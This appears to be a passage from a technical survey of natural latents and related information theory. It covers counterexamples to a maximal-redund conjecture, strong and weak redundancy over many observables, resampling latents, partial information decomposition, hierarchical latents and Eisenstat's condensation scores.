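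The same construction rules out replacing Cε in the conjecture with √ε, ε log₂(1/ε) or any other function that tends to zero with ε. We can choose q small enough that the allowed error is less than half a bit, then choose n large enough to force an error close to 1 bit. Giving Ω a larger redundancy allowance doesn't help either, since we can increase n to compensate.

Noise that affects all the bits together takes much less information to record than noise that affects each one separately. In Pochuev's pair, a single yes-or-no fact, whether Y is blank, accounts for all the differences between X and Y. Recording that fact takes h(ε) bits, and a copy of Y includes it. In the reader's pair, each bit may differ from its partner, independently of the rest. A copy of Y includes all n of these facts, so its redundancy error is n h(q) bits. For a thousand bits with q = 0.01, this is about 81 bits.

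### Measuring errors against shared information

People could also earn part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem. Whether a similar theorem could still hold depends on how much we are willing to change the conjecture.

The reader who proposed the noisy bits also suggested allowing a larger error for latents that contain more shared information. A copy of all n bits has n times the redundancy error of a copy of one bit, but it also contains n times as much shared information, so the ratio of error to shared information is the same for both.

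The reader measured shared information by subtracting a latent's noise, H(Ω|X,Y), and the larger of its two redundancy errors from its entropy. This leaves the smaller of I(Ω;X) and I(Ω;Y). The reader then proposed judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared, perhaps leaving the noise out of the total. With q = 0.01, that fraction is 92 percent whether the redund copies one bit or all of them. In Pochuev's pair, it is 1 − ε in both cases. By this measure, both counterexamples have an obvious maximal redund, the copy of X.

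This is a reasonable way to measure error, since 1 bit matters much less in a latent that carries a million bits than in one that carries two. But the definition of maximality must also change. Let Y be a string of 1,000 random bits, and let X be the same string followed by a million private bits. The shared string is an exact natural latent, so it ought to be the maximal redund. But by the new standard, the string plus any one private bit is also an excellent redund, because 99.9 percent of it is shared. If Ω must contain every such redund almost completely, it must contain almost all of the million private bits, so only about 0.1 percent of Ω is shared. We can avoid this by letting Ω omit a small fraction of each redund instead of a small number of bits.

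Even then, a bound proportional to ε looks doubtful. Let X and Y share a million identical bits and also contain a billion noisy pairs, with q chosen so that copying one noisy bit adds 0.01 bits of redundancy error. A latent made of the million identical bits and 10,000 noisy ones has a redundancy error of 100 bits, or about 0.01 percent of its entropy. If Ω contains only the identical bits, it omits about 1 percent of that latent. If Ω is a copy of X, most of its entropy comes from the noisy bits, and its redundancy error is about 1 percent of its entropy. Both choices have relative errors about a hundred times as large as those of the redund they should contain. In general, examples of this kind give relative errors of about √ε for these two obvious choices. Some other latent might do better, and a bound of order √ε might hold even if none does.

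### Restricting the variables

Another option is to keep the original measure of error but no longer require the conjecture to hold for every pair of variables. The reader guessed that it might hold for variables whose structure is approximately a sparse hierarchy, and thought that physics might favour such variables in the real world.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* develops a similar idea for what it calls "well-abstracting universes", where the information shared by a group of variables can be extracted as a separate variable. The post relates this to partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory in which researchers try to divide the information in several variables into shared, unique and synergistic parts. They have not agreed on how to measure the information that many variables share. According to the post, this should matter little in a well-abstracting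 universe, because the shared information already comes in separate pieces.

Another reader of the bounty post had linked to an impossibility result as probably relevant to the conjecture. Someone replied that a maximal redund Ω doesn't have to capture all the redundant information in the observables. It only has to contain the information that some other redund can contain, so it can leave out any shared information that doesn't fit into a redund. The noisy bits show that even this weaker requirement can't always be met, because each piece fits into a redund by itself but the pieces don't all fit into the same one.

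They also show what a useful restriction would have to exclude. If X and Y consist of separate factors and the shared factors are identical, the component label contains all the shared factors and no error arises. But if we add a little independent noise to each of many shared factors, we get the reader's counterexample, whose structure is about as simple and sparse as possible. So a restriction that limits the noise in each factor must also limit the total noise or the number of noisy factors.

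The error bound could instead depend on the pair. For a single symmetric binary pair with q = 0.01, the Pinsker estimate implies that a redund with errors of at most 0.00003 bits can reveal only about 0.1 bits about X. With still smaller errors it reveals even less, so the constant latent becomes a maximal redund in the limit. But this result is not useful for the copy of X, whose error is 0.081 bits, and approximate redunds like that copy motivated the conjecture. A bound that depends on the rarest combination of values brings back much of the fragility of the exact theory.

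The clearest restriction that works is to require a good natural latent. If some latent mediates to within μ bits, then any Γ with redundancy errors of at most ε adds at most μ + 2ε bits to what the latent reveals about the observables. If the latent's own redundancy errors are also small, it is an approximate maximal redund, and by Lorell's theorem we can replace it with a function of the observables. The restriction covers Pochuev's pair, where a copy of Y has a total error of h(ε), but not a long series of noisy bits, because the smallest total error of independent pairs grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

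## What changes with more than two observables?

With more than two observables, we have to choose how redundant a latent must be. This choice determines whether some sets of variables have a natural latent, and whether the error added by making a latent deterministic must grow with the number of observables.

Mediation needs no such choice. A latent Λ mediates if X₁, ..., Xₙ are all independent given Λ, and the mediation error is

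H(X₁|Λ) + ... + H(Xₙ|Λ) − H(X₁, ..., Xₙ|Λ).

This is the conditional total correlation, the number of bits that someone who knows the latent would waste by encoding each observable separately. For two observables, it equals I(X;Y|Λ).

Write X₋ᵢ for all the observables except Xᵢ. Strong redundancy requires any single observable to reveal the latent, so its errors are

I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) (stochastic) and H(Λ|Xᵢ) (deterministic), for each i.

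Weak redundancy requires only that all the observables but one reveal it, so its errors are

I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) (stochastic) and H(Λ|X₋ᵢ) (deterministic), for each i.

Conditions between these two extremes require any k of the n observables to reveal the latent. A latent that meets one of these conditions also meets the weaker ones, because seeing more observables never makes the latent harder to work out. With two observables, the strong and weak conditions are the same.

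The temperature of a gas is strongly redundant, because a thermometer in any one chunk is enough to measure it. The bias of a die is only weakly redundant over 1,000 single rolls. Any 999 of them give almost the same estimate as all 1,000, but one roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell began with the weak condition and switched to the strong one in 2024 because it gave much better error bounds.

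### Three bits and their parity

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be their parity, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. The triple has 2 bits of entropy, and the separate entropies of X₁, X₂ and X₃ sum to 3 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

Under strong redundancy, this triple has no exact natural latent. Every combination of X₁ and X₂ can occur, so by the connected-component argument, any latent that satisfies strong redundancy exactly is independent of the observables. Such a latent explains none of the one bit of dependence among them.

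Under weak redundancy, the triple itself is an exact natural latent. It mediates trivially because it fixes all three observables, and any two of the bits determine it. The three observables therefore count as having 2 bits in common, even though no two of them share any information.

### A thousand single tosses

Suppose we treat each of n tosses of the coin of unknown bias as a separate observable, instead of grouping them into two batches. The bias still mediates exactly. Since m tosses give about ½ log₂ m − 0.60 bits about the bias, the last toss adds

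I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ≈ (½ log₂ e)/n ≈ 0.72/n bits.

The n weak redundancy errors add up to about 0.72 bits, however many tosses there are. The strong errors are much larger. With 1,000 tosses, each is 4.10 bits, because a single toss gives only 0.28 bits of information about the bias and all 1,000 together give 4.38.

The table compares several latents for 1,000 tosses. The bins in its last row are narrower near 0 and 1, where the tosses give a more precise estimate of the bias. All the errors use the stochastic definition, but the deterministic definition gives the same errors for every latent except the bias.

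| Latent | Mediation error, bits | Strong redundancy errors, total | Weak redundancy errors, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 274 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 4,100 | 0.72 |
| Exact number of heads | 4.9 | 9,690 | 722 |
| Number of heads, 12 bins | 2.3 | 3,110 | 6.7 |

Under strong redundancy, the constant latent is the best of the four. Under weak redundancy, the bias is hundreds of times better than the constant. The number of heads is a poor latent under either definition, even though it contains all the information the tosses provide about the bias. The tosses are dependent given the number of heads, because that number and 999 of the tosses determine the last one. Each toss also adds information about the number of heads.

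### Translating between agents

The guarantee for two agents extends easily under strong redundancy. If each observable nearly determines Alice's latent Γ, we can pick any two of them and ignore the rest:

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Λ) + H(Γ|Xᵢ) + H(Γ|Xⱼ).

Here Λ is Bob's latent. The bound doesn't grow with n, and the best pair gives the smallest one.

Under weak redundancy, no pair is enough. We have to add the observables one at a time, and each addition costs something:

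H(Γ|Λ) ≤ (n − 1) × (mediation error of Λ) + H(Γ|X₋₁) + ... + H(Γ|X₋ₙ).

When Λ mediates exactly, the error bound is just the sum of the redundancy errors. If each of these is at most ε, the bound is still proportional to n.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observables into a few large chunks, such as two batches of 500 rolls. This greatly reduces the error for a deterministic latent. Among the latents in the table that are functions of the tosses, the binned number of heads does best, with a total error of 9.0 bits under weak redundancy. If the observables are instead two batches of 500 tosses, rounding the proportion of heads in the first batch gives a total error of about 1.3 bits. Part of the improvement arises because the latent no longer has to explain the dependence among tosses within a batch.

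### Making a latent deterministic

A reader used GPT 5.6 to extend Lorell's two-variable theorem to any number of observables and proved the result in Lean. Under the extended theorem, if a good stochastic natural latent exists, so does a good deterministic one. This holds for strong redundancy, weak redundancy and every level in between. Like the original, the theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but its bound depends on the number of observables.

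Under strong redundancy, Lorell's two-variable theorem implies a bound that doesn't depend on n. Let T be the total stochastic error of Λ, and divide the observables into pairs, leaving one out if n is odd. For each pair, add the two observables' redundancy errors and the dependence that Λ leaves between them. These sums total at most T, so some pair, say X₁ and X₂, has a sum of at most about 2T/n. The theorem then gives a function Γ of X₁ and X₂ whose error for that pair is at most about 2CT/n.

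Any other observable Xⱼ also nearly determines Γ, because Λ nearly determines Γ by the guarantee for two agents, and Xⱼ contains nearly all the information about Λ that the observables contain together. Γ mediates almost as well as Λ, because it contains nearly all the information that Λ gives about the observables. Apart from Λ's own errors, these steps add error equal to a fixed multiple of T/n for each of the n observables, and therefore a fixed multiple of T in all. The total deterministic error is at most (3C + 3)T. Since C is below 7, the factor 3C + 3 is less than 24 for any number of observables.

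Under weak redundancy, the factor has to grow with n, as the single tosses show. The bias has a stochastic error of about 0.72 bits for any large n, but the error of the best binned number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of n, from about 9 bits for a thousand tosses to about 104 bits for a million.

No other function of the tosses can avoid this growth. Suppose a function Γ determines the bias to within a typical distance w. The remaining uncertainty leaves the tosses dependent, with a mediation error of order nw² when nw² is large. A smaller w reduces this error, but it requires the distribution of Γ to change more times, about 1/w, as the bias goes from 0 to 1.

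The bias can affect Γ only through the tosses. By Russo's formula, a standard result in probability, the chance of any value of Γ changes with the bias no faster than the expected number of tosses whose reversal would change whether Γ takes that value. The average number of tosses on which Γ depends in this way must therefore be at least of order 1/w. Someone who saw all the other tosses would still need each of these to determine Γ, so the weak redundancy errors add up to at least order 1/w. The sum of nw² and 1/w is smallest when w is about n^(−1/3), where it is of order n^(1/3). The factor in any theorem about weak redundancy must grow at least this fast, and some other set of observables might require a larger factor.

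### What is special about pairs

This doesn't show that the tools in the original Lean proof work for n observables. Claude Opus 5 reviewed an early version and warned that they were specific to two variables and might not extend easily.

The clearest example is maximal correlation, which is zero for every pair of bits in the parity triple even though the three bits are dependent. A proof for n observables can't use pairs of single observables to detect that dependence.

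The proof also uses averages of the form E[u(X) v(Y)]. Under strong redundancy, there is a natural counterpart with one factor for each observable. If we give all the errors equal weight, the best stochastic latent satisfies

P(λ|x₁, ..., xₙ) ∝ [ P(λ|x₁) ··· P(λ|xₙ) ]^(2/(n+1)) / P(λ)^((n−1)/(n+1))

wherever its probabilities are positive. Hölder's inequality also has a version for products of n factors.

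Under weak redundancy, the corresponding formula contains factors such as P(λ|x₋ᵢ), each of which depends on n − 1 observables. These factors share observables, so we can't treat them as functions of separate variables. Under strong redundancy, the argument from one good pair avoids these difficulties by applying the two-variable theorem without relying on the details of its proof.

### Computing a latent by resampling

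The existence theorems give no method for finding a latent. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed one that needs only the distribution of the observables. For each i, we independently draw a new value Xᵢ′ from the distribution of Xᵢ given the original values of all the other observables. The latent is the list of new values, X′ = (X₁′, ..., Xₙ′).

Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are batches of 500 rolls of the same die. To get X₁′, we infer a distribution over the die's bias from the other two batches, draw a bias from it, and simulate 500 new rolls. We do the same for X₂′ and X₃′, drawing a new bias each time. The simulated batches preserve the approximate bias, which the originals have in common, but lose the details of individual rolls.

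For this latent, a small strong redundancy error guarantees good mediation between any one observable and the rest. Xⱼ′ has exactly the same joint distribution with X₋ⱼ as Xⱼ has, so H(X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ) = H(X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ′). Therefore

I(X′;X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ) = H(X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ′) − H(X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ,X′)

≥ H(X₋ⱼ|X′) − H(X₋ⱼ|Xⱼ,X′)

= I(Xⱼ;X₋ⱼ|X′).

The left-hand side is a strong redundancy error, and the last line is the dependence that X′ leaves between Xⱼ and everything else.

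Wentworth and Lorell then compared X′ with the best possible latent. If some latent has a mediation error of ε_med and strong redundancy errors of at most ε_red, their proof gives

strong redundancy error of X′ ≤ 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The proof assumes at least three observables. If a strongly redundant latent mediates, then any one observable nearly mediates between two others, because each observable reveals the latent. X₁′ therefore depends on X₂ and X₃ only through information available from either one alone. The latent contains that information and X₁ reveals the latent, so X₁ predicts X₁′ nearly as well as X₂ and X₃ do together.

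With two observables, X₁′ comes from X₂ alone, and the proof lacks the step that compares X₂ with X₃. Wentworth and Lorell expected the proof to extend to this case, but the two-bit example that disproved their later resampling theorem rules that out. In that example, redrawing X from Y, which is half of the procedure, can by itself multiply the error by any factor.

Wentworth and Lorell tested the method on 24 noisy measurements of a single number θ. Both θ and the noise were normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the noise was half that of θ. X′ did almost exactly as well as θ itself:

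| Latent | Mediation error, bits | One strong redundancy error | One weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 2.139 | 0.0304 |
| X′ | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.0301 |

The theorem also gives a lower limit on the combined errors of any latent. Since X′ has a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits, no latent for these measurements can have 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured that X′ is a good natural latent whenever a good one exists, but they proved this only for strong redundancy, and there was no such theorem for weak redundancy. Resampling does work for the parity triple. Any two bits determine the third, so resampling reproduces all three, and X′ is the exact weak natural latent.

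An older version of the method repeats the resampling many times. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a stick measured n times, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. Each round redraws the length from the n measurements, then redraws all the measurements from the new length. This shifts the estimated length by roughly σ/√n in a random direction, so after t rounds it drifts by about σ√(t/n). If t is much smaller than n, the length barely changes, but if t is much larger, the original length is lost. What counts as conserved therefore depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows faster. The 2024 method avoids this problem by using a single round, which is one reason to prefer it.

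### Why there is no standard measure of shared information

Partial information decomposition offers no agreed measure of the information that n variables share. An agreed measure would allow a simpler approach, which is to measure that information and then look for a latent that contains it. The method divides the information that several source variables give about a target into separate amounts. With two sources, there are four: what both reveal, what only the first reveals, what only the second reveals, and what they reveal only in combination.

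Mutual information supplies three equations for these four unknowns. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) count 18 unknowns and 7 equations for three sources, and 166 unknowns and 15 equations for four. Any decomposition therefore needs further assumptions, and researchers disagree about which ones to make.

The redundancy lattice organizes these amounts. Each label lists the groups of sources that can each supply the same piece of information. For example, {1}{23} is the information that X₁ supplies alone and that X₂ and X₃ supply only together. Strong redundancy over three observables is {1}{2}{3}, and weak redundancy is {12}{13}{23}. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof suggested describing redunds this way, since the lattice covers every condition in between, including ones that treat the observables differently.

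The parity triple is also a problem for the decomposition. Let the target be all three bits. X₁ gives 1 bit of information about the target, and X₂ and X₃ can give the same bit together but not separately, so that bit belongs under {1}{23}. By symmetry, another bit belongs under {2}{13} and a third under {3}{12}. These add up to 3 bits, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy.

Matthias and colleagues prove that no formula can resolve this for three or more sources while meeting three reasonable requirements: no amount is negative, relabeling the values doesn't change any amount, and two independent sources share no information about a target that consists of just those two sources. They also show that the first two requirements conflict with a chain rule for shared information, even with only two sources.

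Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the lattice itself is the problem. They build two systems, each from three parity triples, and give each source one bit from every triple. The target consists of one bit from each triple, each held by a different source. The three target bits are independent in the first system, but in the second, the third bit is the parity of the other two. Both systems have 1 bit under each of the three labels {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, but the sources give 3 bits about the target in the first system and 2 in the second. No formula can therefore calculate the total from these amounts alone. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar pair of systems to show that no lattice-based decomposition is consistent for every set of three sources.

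Another approach is to look for a shared variable instead of a shared amount. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, defines redundancy as the most information about the target that any variable can carry while being less informative than every source. If "less informative" means that each source must determine the variable, and the target is all the sources together, this redundancy is the Gács–Körner common information for n variables. Lyu and colleagues use this measure for three variables. It equals the entropy of the largest exact strong redund, so it is zero for the parity triple, and it is as fragile as the component label for two observables.

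Natural latents avoid the impossibility results because their definition doesn't require separate amounts that add up to a total. Under weak redundancy, each bit of the parity triple is an exact redund with 1 bit of entropy. Combining all three gives a variable with 2 bits of entropy, since any two determine the third. The three separate entropies sum to 3 bits, but this isn't a contradiction because the sum doesn't have to match the entropy of the combined variable.

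The need to choose a level of redundancy does carry over. The parity triple has an exact natural latent under weak redundancy and none under strong redundancy. Its distribution doesn't determine which level to use, so the choice has to depend on the application. Two agents who each see only one observable need strong redundancy to refer to the same thing, but weak redundancy may be enough if each sees nearly all the observables.

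## Can natural latents be built into a hierarchy?

Some sets of variables have no single good latent, because different groups of them share different things. We can instead look for a latent for each group, and then for a latent over those latents. In simple exact cases this recovers the whole structure. But choosing the groups is hard, and nobody has proved a general bound on how errors build up when we convert stochastic latents level by level.

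### Four observables in two pairs

Let T, A and B be independent fair bits, and let

X₁ = X₂ = (T, A), and X₃ = X₄ = (T, B).

The separate entropies of the four observables add up to 8 bits and their joint entropy is 3 bits, so there are 5 bits of dependence to explain.

Any single observable determines T, so T satisfies strong redundancy exactly. Given T, the observables' individual entropies add up to 4 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the mediation error is 2 bits. Under strong redundancy, no other latent has a smaller total error. Adding A to the latent would remove 1 bit of mediation error but add 2 bits of redundancy error, because neither X₃ nor X₄ contains A. Adding B would change the errors by the same amounts, and adding only partial information about either bit wouldn't reduce the total error.

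Under weak redundancy, the three bits together are an exact natural latent, because any three observables include at least one from each pair. But this latent is just a copy of all the data, and it doesn't record that A belongs to the first pair and B to the second.

We can also treat the pairs separately. X₁ and X₂ are identical, so L = (T, A) is an exact natural latent for them, and M = (T, B) is one for X₃ and X₄. L and M are random variables too, so we can treat them as observables. They share T and each has a private bit, as in the three-coin example, so T is an exact natural latent over them. L explains the 2 bits shared by X₁ and X₂, M the 2 bits shared by X₃ and X₄, and T the 1 bit shared by L and M. Together they account for all 5 bits, with no error at either level.

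### Which groups should we choose?

Suppose we had paired X₁ with X₃ and X₂ with X₄. T is an exact natural latent for each pair, and the latent over these two latents is also T. Every step has zero error, but the hierarchy omits A and B and leaves 2 bits of dependence unexplained.

We can't detect this mistake from the errors within each pair, because A is shared between the pairs. We also have to check that each pair's latent makes the pair independent of everything outside it. L passes this check, since X₁ and X₂ give no more information about X₃ and X₄ once we know L. T fails for the pair X₁ and X₃, because X₁ still reveals A once we know T, and X₂ contains A.

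Wentworth and Lorell's advice to group many observables into a few large chunks runs into the same difficulty. For 1,000 rolls of one die, it doesn't matter which rolls go into which batch, but here the grouping changes the latent. If the chunks are (X₁, X₂) and (X₃, X₄), their exact natural latent is T. If the chunks are (X₁, X₃) and (X₂, X₄), their exact natural latent is all three bits. Both latents have zero error, so the errors give no reason to prefer one grouping.

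Trying every group becomes impractical as the number of observables grows. There are 11 groups of two or more among four observables, and more than a billion among 30. Groups can also overlap, as when one person works for a company and belongs to a political movement, so the right structure may not be a tree.

Sometimes many hierarchies are equally good. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Sam Eisenstat considers the successive positions of a random walk. Given the position at any one time, the earlier and later positions are independent. We can therefore cut the series at any time, use the position there as a latent, and cut each part again. Every tree of cuts satisfies the required independences exactly, but different trees have different latents.

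For example, suppose a walk starts at zero and moves one step up or down each time. One tree's first cut is at time 500, and another's is at time 480. The position at time 500 has 5.5 bits of entropy, and knowing the position at time 480 reduces this to 3.2 bits. If the second tree also has finer cuts at times 496 and 504, knowing those two positions reduces it to 1.5 bits. Eisenstat expects a few latents in one tree to give a good estimate of each latent in the other, even without a one-to-one match.

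### How errors accumulate with depth

Suppose X nearly determines Λ₁, and Λ₁ nearly determines a higher latent Λ₂. By the chain rule,

H(Λ₂|X) ≤ H(Λ₁|X) + H(Λ₂|Λ₁,X)

≤ H(Λ₁|X) + H(Λ₂|Λ₁).

Repeating this for k levels gives

H(Λₖ|X) ≤ H(Λ₁|X) + H(Λ₂|Λ₁) + ... + H(Λₖ|Λₖ₋₁).

Deterministic redundancy errors therefore add up in the worst case. If X and the latents are each a fair bit, and each latent differs from the bit below it 1% of the time, each link has an error of 0.081 bits. The bound for ten links is 0.81 bits, but the actual uncertainty is 0.44 bits, partly because two flips can cancel.

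A binary tree over 1,024 observables has ten levels, so the redundancy bound for each observable has ten terms, but mediation errors add up over the whole tree. Suppose we generate the variables from the top down, drawing each one using only the latent directly above it. The KL divergence between the true distribution and this model is a sum over the variables, where each term is the information a variable shares with all those drawn before it, given the latent directly above. The tree has 2,047 variables, so many small errors can add up to a large total. The sum also includes any dependence between groups, so the wrong pairing in the four-variable example increases it.

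Stochastic latents are harder to stack, because H(Λ₁|X) can be large even when the stochastic errors are small. We can use Lorell's theorem to convert such a latent into a deterministic one with at most C times its total error. If we convert each level before looking for the next, and always find a stochastic latent with error ε over the converted latents, each new level has an error of at most Cε after conversion, and these errors again only add.

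But suppose we start with a finished hierarchy of stochastic latents. Converting the bottom level introduces errors of up to Cε and changes the observables for the second level. The second-level latent had an error of ε over the old observables, and its error over the new ones may be larger by some multiple of Cε. Converting this latent multiplies its error by C again. Even if each level's error were added to the next level's only once, the error bound after three levels would be (C + C² + C³)ε, which is 399ε if C is 7 and 14ε if C is 2.

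This growth is inferred from applying Lorell's theorem repeatedly, and no published theorem establishes whether the actual errors must grow this way. Lorell's theorem gives an upper bound for one level, and the worst cases at successive levels may never occur together. Wider groups would also reduce the number of conversions, since 1,000 observables need only three levels in groups of ten, compared with ten levels in pairs. Under strong redundancy, the conversion factor stays bounded however large the group is.

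### Adding latents and searching again

Daniel C, the reader who suggested describing redunds with the redundancy lattice, also proposed a way to build a hierarchy. We first find Pareto-optimal latents, judging each by how well it mediates, how many groups of observables determine it, and how small those groups are. We then add the latents to the original variables and search again, so new latents can be functions of old ones.

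The proposal allows overlapping groups. For example, X₁ and X₂ together might determine a latent, and so might X₂ and X₃, even if X₂ alone does not. Daniel C suggests using these latents for agents who see different but overlapping observations. To find what some of the agents have in common, we would look up the latents that every one of them can determine from its own observations.

In the two-pair example, the first search can find L and M, and the second can find T as a latent over them. But adding latents duplicates information. Including L, M and T raises the total correlation from 5 bits to 10, although we have learned nothing new about the observables. A later search would have to exclude the dependence created by earlier ones.

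The search also becomes much larger, since the redundancy lattice for seven variables has about 2.4 trillion elements. Daniel C offers the idea as a direction for research, without a theorem or an error bound.

### Removing what larger groups share

Thane Ruthenis proposed a more explicit procedure in 2025, in the first of a series of posts on well-abstracting universes. For every group of observables, we define a variable that contains all the information its members have in common. If one group lies inside another, we remove from the smaller group's variable whatever the larger group's variable already contains. We then discard any variables left with no information. The aim is to describe the observables completely while minimizing the sum of the entropies of the remaining variables, which Ruthenis calls abstraction factors.

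In the two-pair example, the group of all four observables gives T. The group X₁ and X₂ gives (T, A), and removing T leaves A. The group X₃ and X₄ leaves B in the same way. All other groups of two or more share only T, so removing T leaves nothing. The three factors have 3 bits of entropy in total, which equals the joint entropy of the observables.

We recover L by recombining A with T, which Ruthenis calls restoring a factor. In a toy shop, one factor might distinguish toys from other products and another might distinguish cars from other toys. The second factor may have no clear meaning without the first.

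In the two-pair example, we could replace A with a bit that records whether A and T match. This bit is also independent of T, and together with T it determines L just as well. The procedure therefore doesn't identify A uniquely, but both choices restore the same variable, up to relabeling.

Ruthenis also argues that a factor becomes a natural latent for the variables below it when we fix the other factors that contribute to them. For instance, A is an exact natural latent for X₁ and X₂ given T. The argument is informal and covers the exact case, with no bound on approximation errors. It assumes we can extract the shared information as functions of the observables.

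That assumption can fail in two places. Defining the variable for each group requires a maximal redund, and approximate maximal redunds don't always exist. The removal step can also fail, even when everything is exact. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the same variable Q, with three equally likely values, and X₃ and X₄ both record only whether Q has its first value. Once we know X₃, Q has 0.667 bits of entropy left. But any function of Q that supplies the missing information has to distinguish the second and third values, so it has at least 0.918 bits. The factors' entropies then add up to at least 1.84 bits, although Q has only 1.58.

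Information that appears only in combinations of variables, such as the parity of two bits, causes another problem. Ruthenis proposes adding a variable for each such combination and then running the same procedure. For two independent bits, this adds their parity as a third variable, so the description has 3 bits when 2 are enough. Ruthenis acknowledges the double counting and has only tentative ideas for avoiding it.

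The procedure also takes the observables as given. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* says that its tools are not enough, because structures can move. For example, a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, keeps its identity as it crosses the grid, but the cells that make it up change. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* considers how to assemble a suitable set of variables, but still asks for a way to formalize the problem.

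### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation evaluates a collection of latents together. It allows one latent Y_G for every group G of observables, though most of these latents are usually constant. Y_G contributes to the members of G, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it.

In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for at least one of them. A good collection keeps the fetched pile small for every combination of questions.

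For a set S of observables, the size of the pile is the conditioned score:

score(S) = Σ H(Y_G | latents of all groups strictly containing G),

summed over every group G that has a member in S. The score is never below H(X_S), the joint entropy of the observables in S. If the two are equal for every S, the condensation is perfect. Because the score uses conditional entropies, it avoids the problem with the three-valued variable. Q costs 0.667 bits once we know the information it shares with the larger group.

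The table gives the scores for four collections of latents in the two-pair example, in bits.

| Latents | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ and X₃ | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of each observable | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| T for all four, plus a private bit for each | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| T, A and B for all four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T for all four, A for the first pair, B for the second | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
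| Joint entropy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only the hierarchy in the fourth row matches the joint entropy every time. Using T alone as the shared latent takes 2 extra bits for all four observables, which is its mediation error. Using all three bits takes 1 extra bit for X₁, which is the uncertainty about B given only X₁.

The same relation holds for any single latent Λ. If Λ contributes to every observable and the only other latents are separate copies of the observables, then

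score(S) − H(X_S) = mediation error of Λ within S + H(Λ|X_S).

Under strong redundancy, a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a condensation whose scores are at most 2ε above the joint entropy. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) proves this bound and two results in the other direction.

For those results, suppose every score is within ε of the joint entropy. Then, for any group of observables, all the latents that contribute to at least two members of the group together form a natural latent for it under weak redundancy, with each error at most ε.

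Strong redundancy requires a smaller collection, containing just the latents that contribute to every member. Any one member determines this collection to within ε bits. If the collection leaves δ bits of uncertainty about the latents that only some members share, its mediation error for a group of m observables is at most ε + mδ. In the two-pair example, δ is zero for X₁ and X₂, but 2 bits for all four observables, because T gives no information about A or B.

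One condensation therefore provides latents for many groups at once. Errors don't multiply with depth, because each score compares the latents directly with the observables. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the hierarchy grows. If 1,000 latents each add 0.01 bits of excess, the score for the whole set is 10 bits too high.

### When two condensations agree

Suppose two people each find a perfect condensation of the same observables, and each combines the latent for a group of observables with the latents for all larger groups that contain it. Eisenstat proved that, for any group, each person's combined latent determines the other's. For example, one person may use A where the other uses a bit that records whether A matches T, but both have the same information once they include T. The guarantee for two deterministic natural latents is the special case in which only one latent is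 shared.

A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations. Information may have leaked from one group's latent into those of nearby groups, so the theorem lets us recover one person's latents from a somewhat larger collection of the other's. The error depends on how well parts of the data determine the latents, and on how far the latents depart from the independences of a perfect hierarchy.

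Good condensations don't always exist, as Demski notes. Three bits whose parity is fixed are an example. For any collection of latents, the scores for the three pairs add up to no more than the scores for the three single bits plus the score for the triple. Each pair has 2 bits of entropy, so the pair scores add up to at least 6 bits. The entropies of the single bits and the triple add up to only 5 bits, so at least one of those four scores must exceed its entropy by at least a quarter of a bit. This happens even though the triple has an exact natural latent under weak redundancy.

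Eisenstat's 2026 post also proposes a condition, almost perfect condensation, for latents that no single observable determines. The condition limits the number of latents and requires a large enough part of each latent's group to nearly determine that latent. The latents must also approximately satisfy the hierarchy's independences. In one example, the latents are the unknown biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. With enough observations of each die, we can estimate its bias even if some observations are missing.

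Eisenstat expects the latents of two almost perfect condensations to match one to one if both condensations keep their groups sufficiently distinct. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat doesn't give full theorem statements or proofs for either claim.

The separation condition is hard to meet when the scales are close together. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. We should be able to recover the overall shape without any observations of the branch. Otherwise, the latent for the overall shape may need information that belongs to the branch. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, the remaining observations may not be enough to recover the overall shape.

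Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) used the score to compare methods of extracting features from data. One test had eight observables and seven hidden yes-or-no variables arranged in a binary tree, with one variable for all eight observables, one for each half and one for each adjacent pair. The best method, a neural network that represents data with a few active features at a time, achieved 86 percent of the saving that the true latents would give. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree. The number of possible groups of observables doubles with each extra observable, so a larger test would need a way to avoid checking them all.
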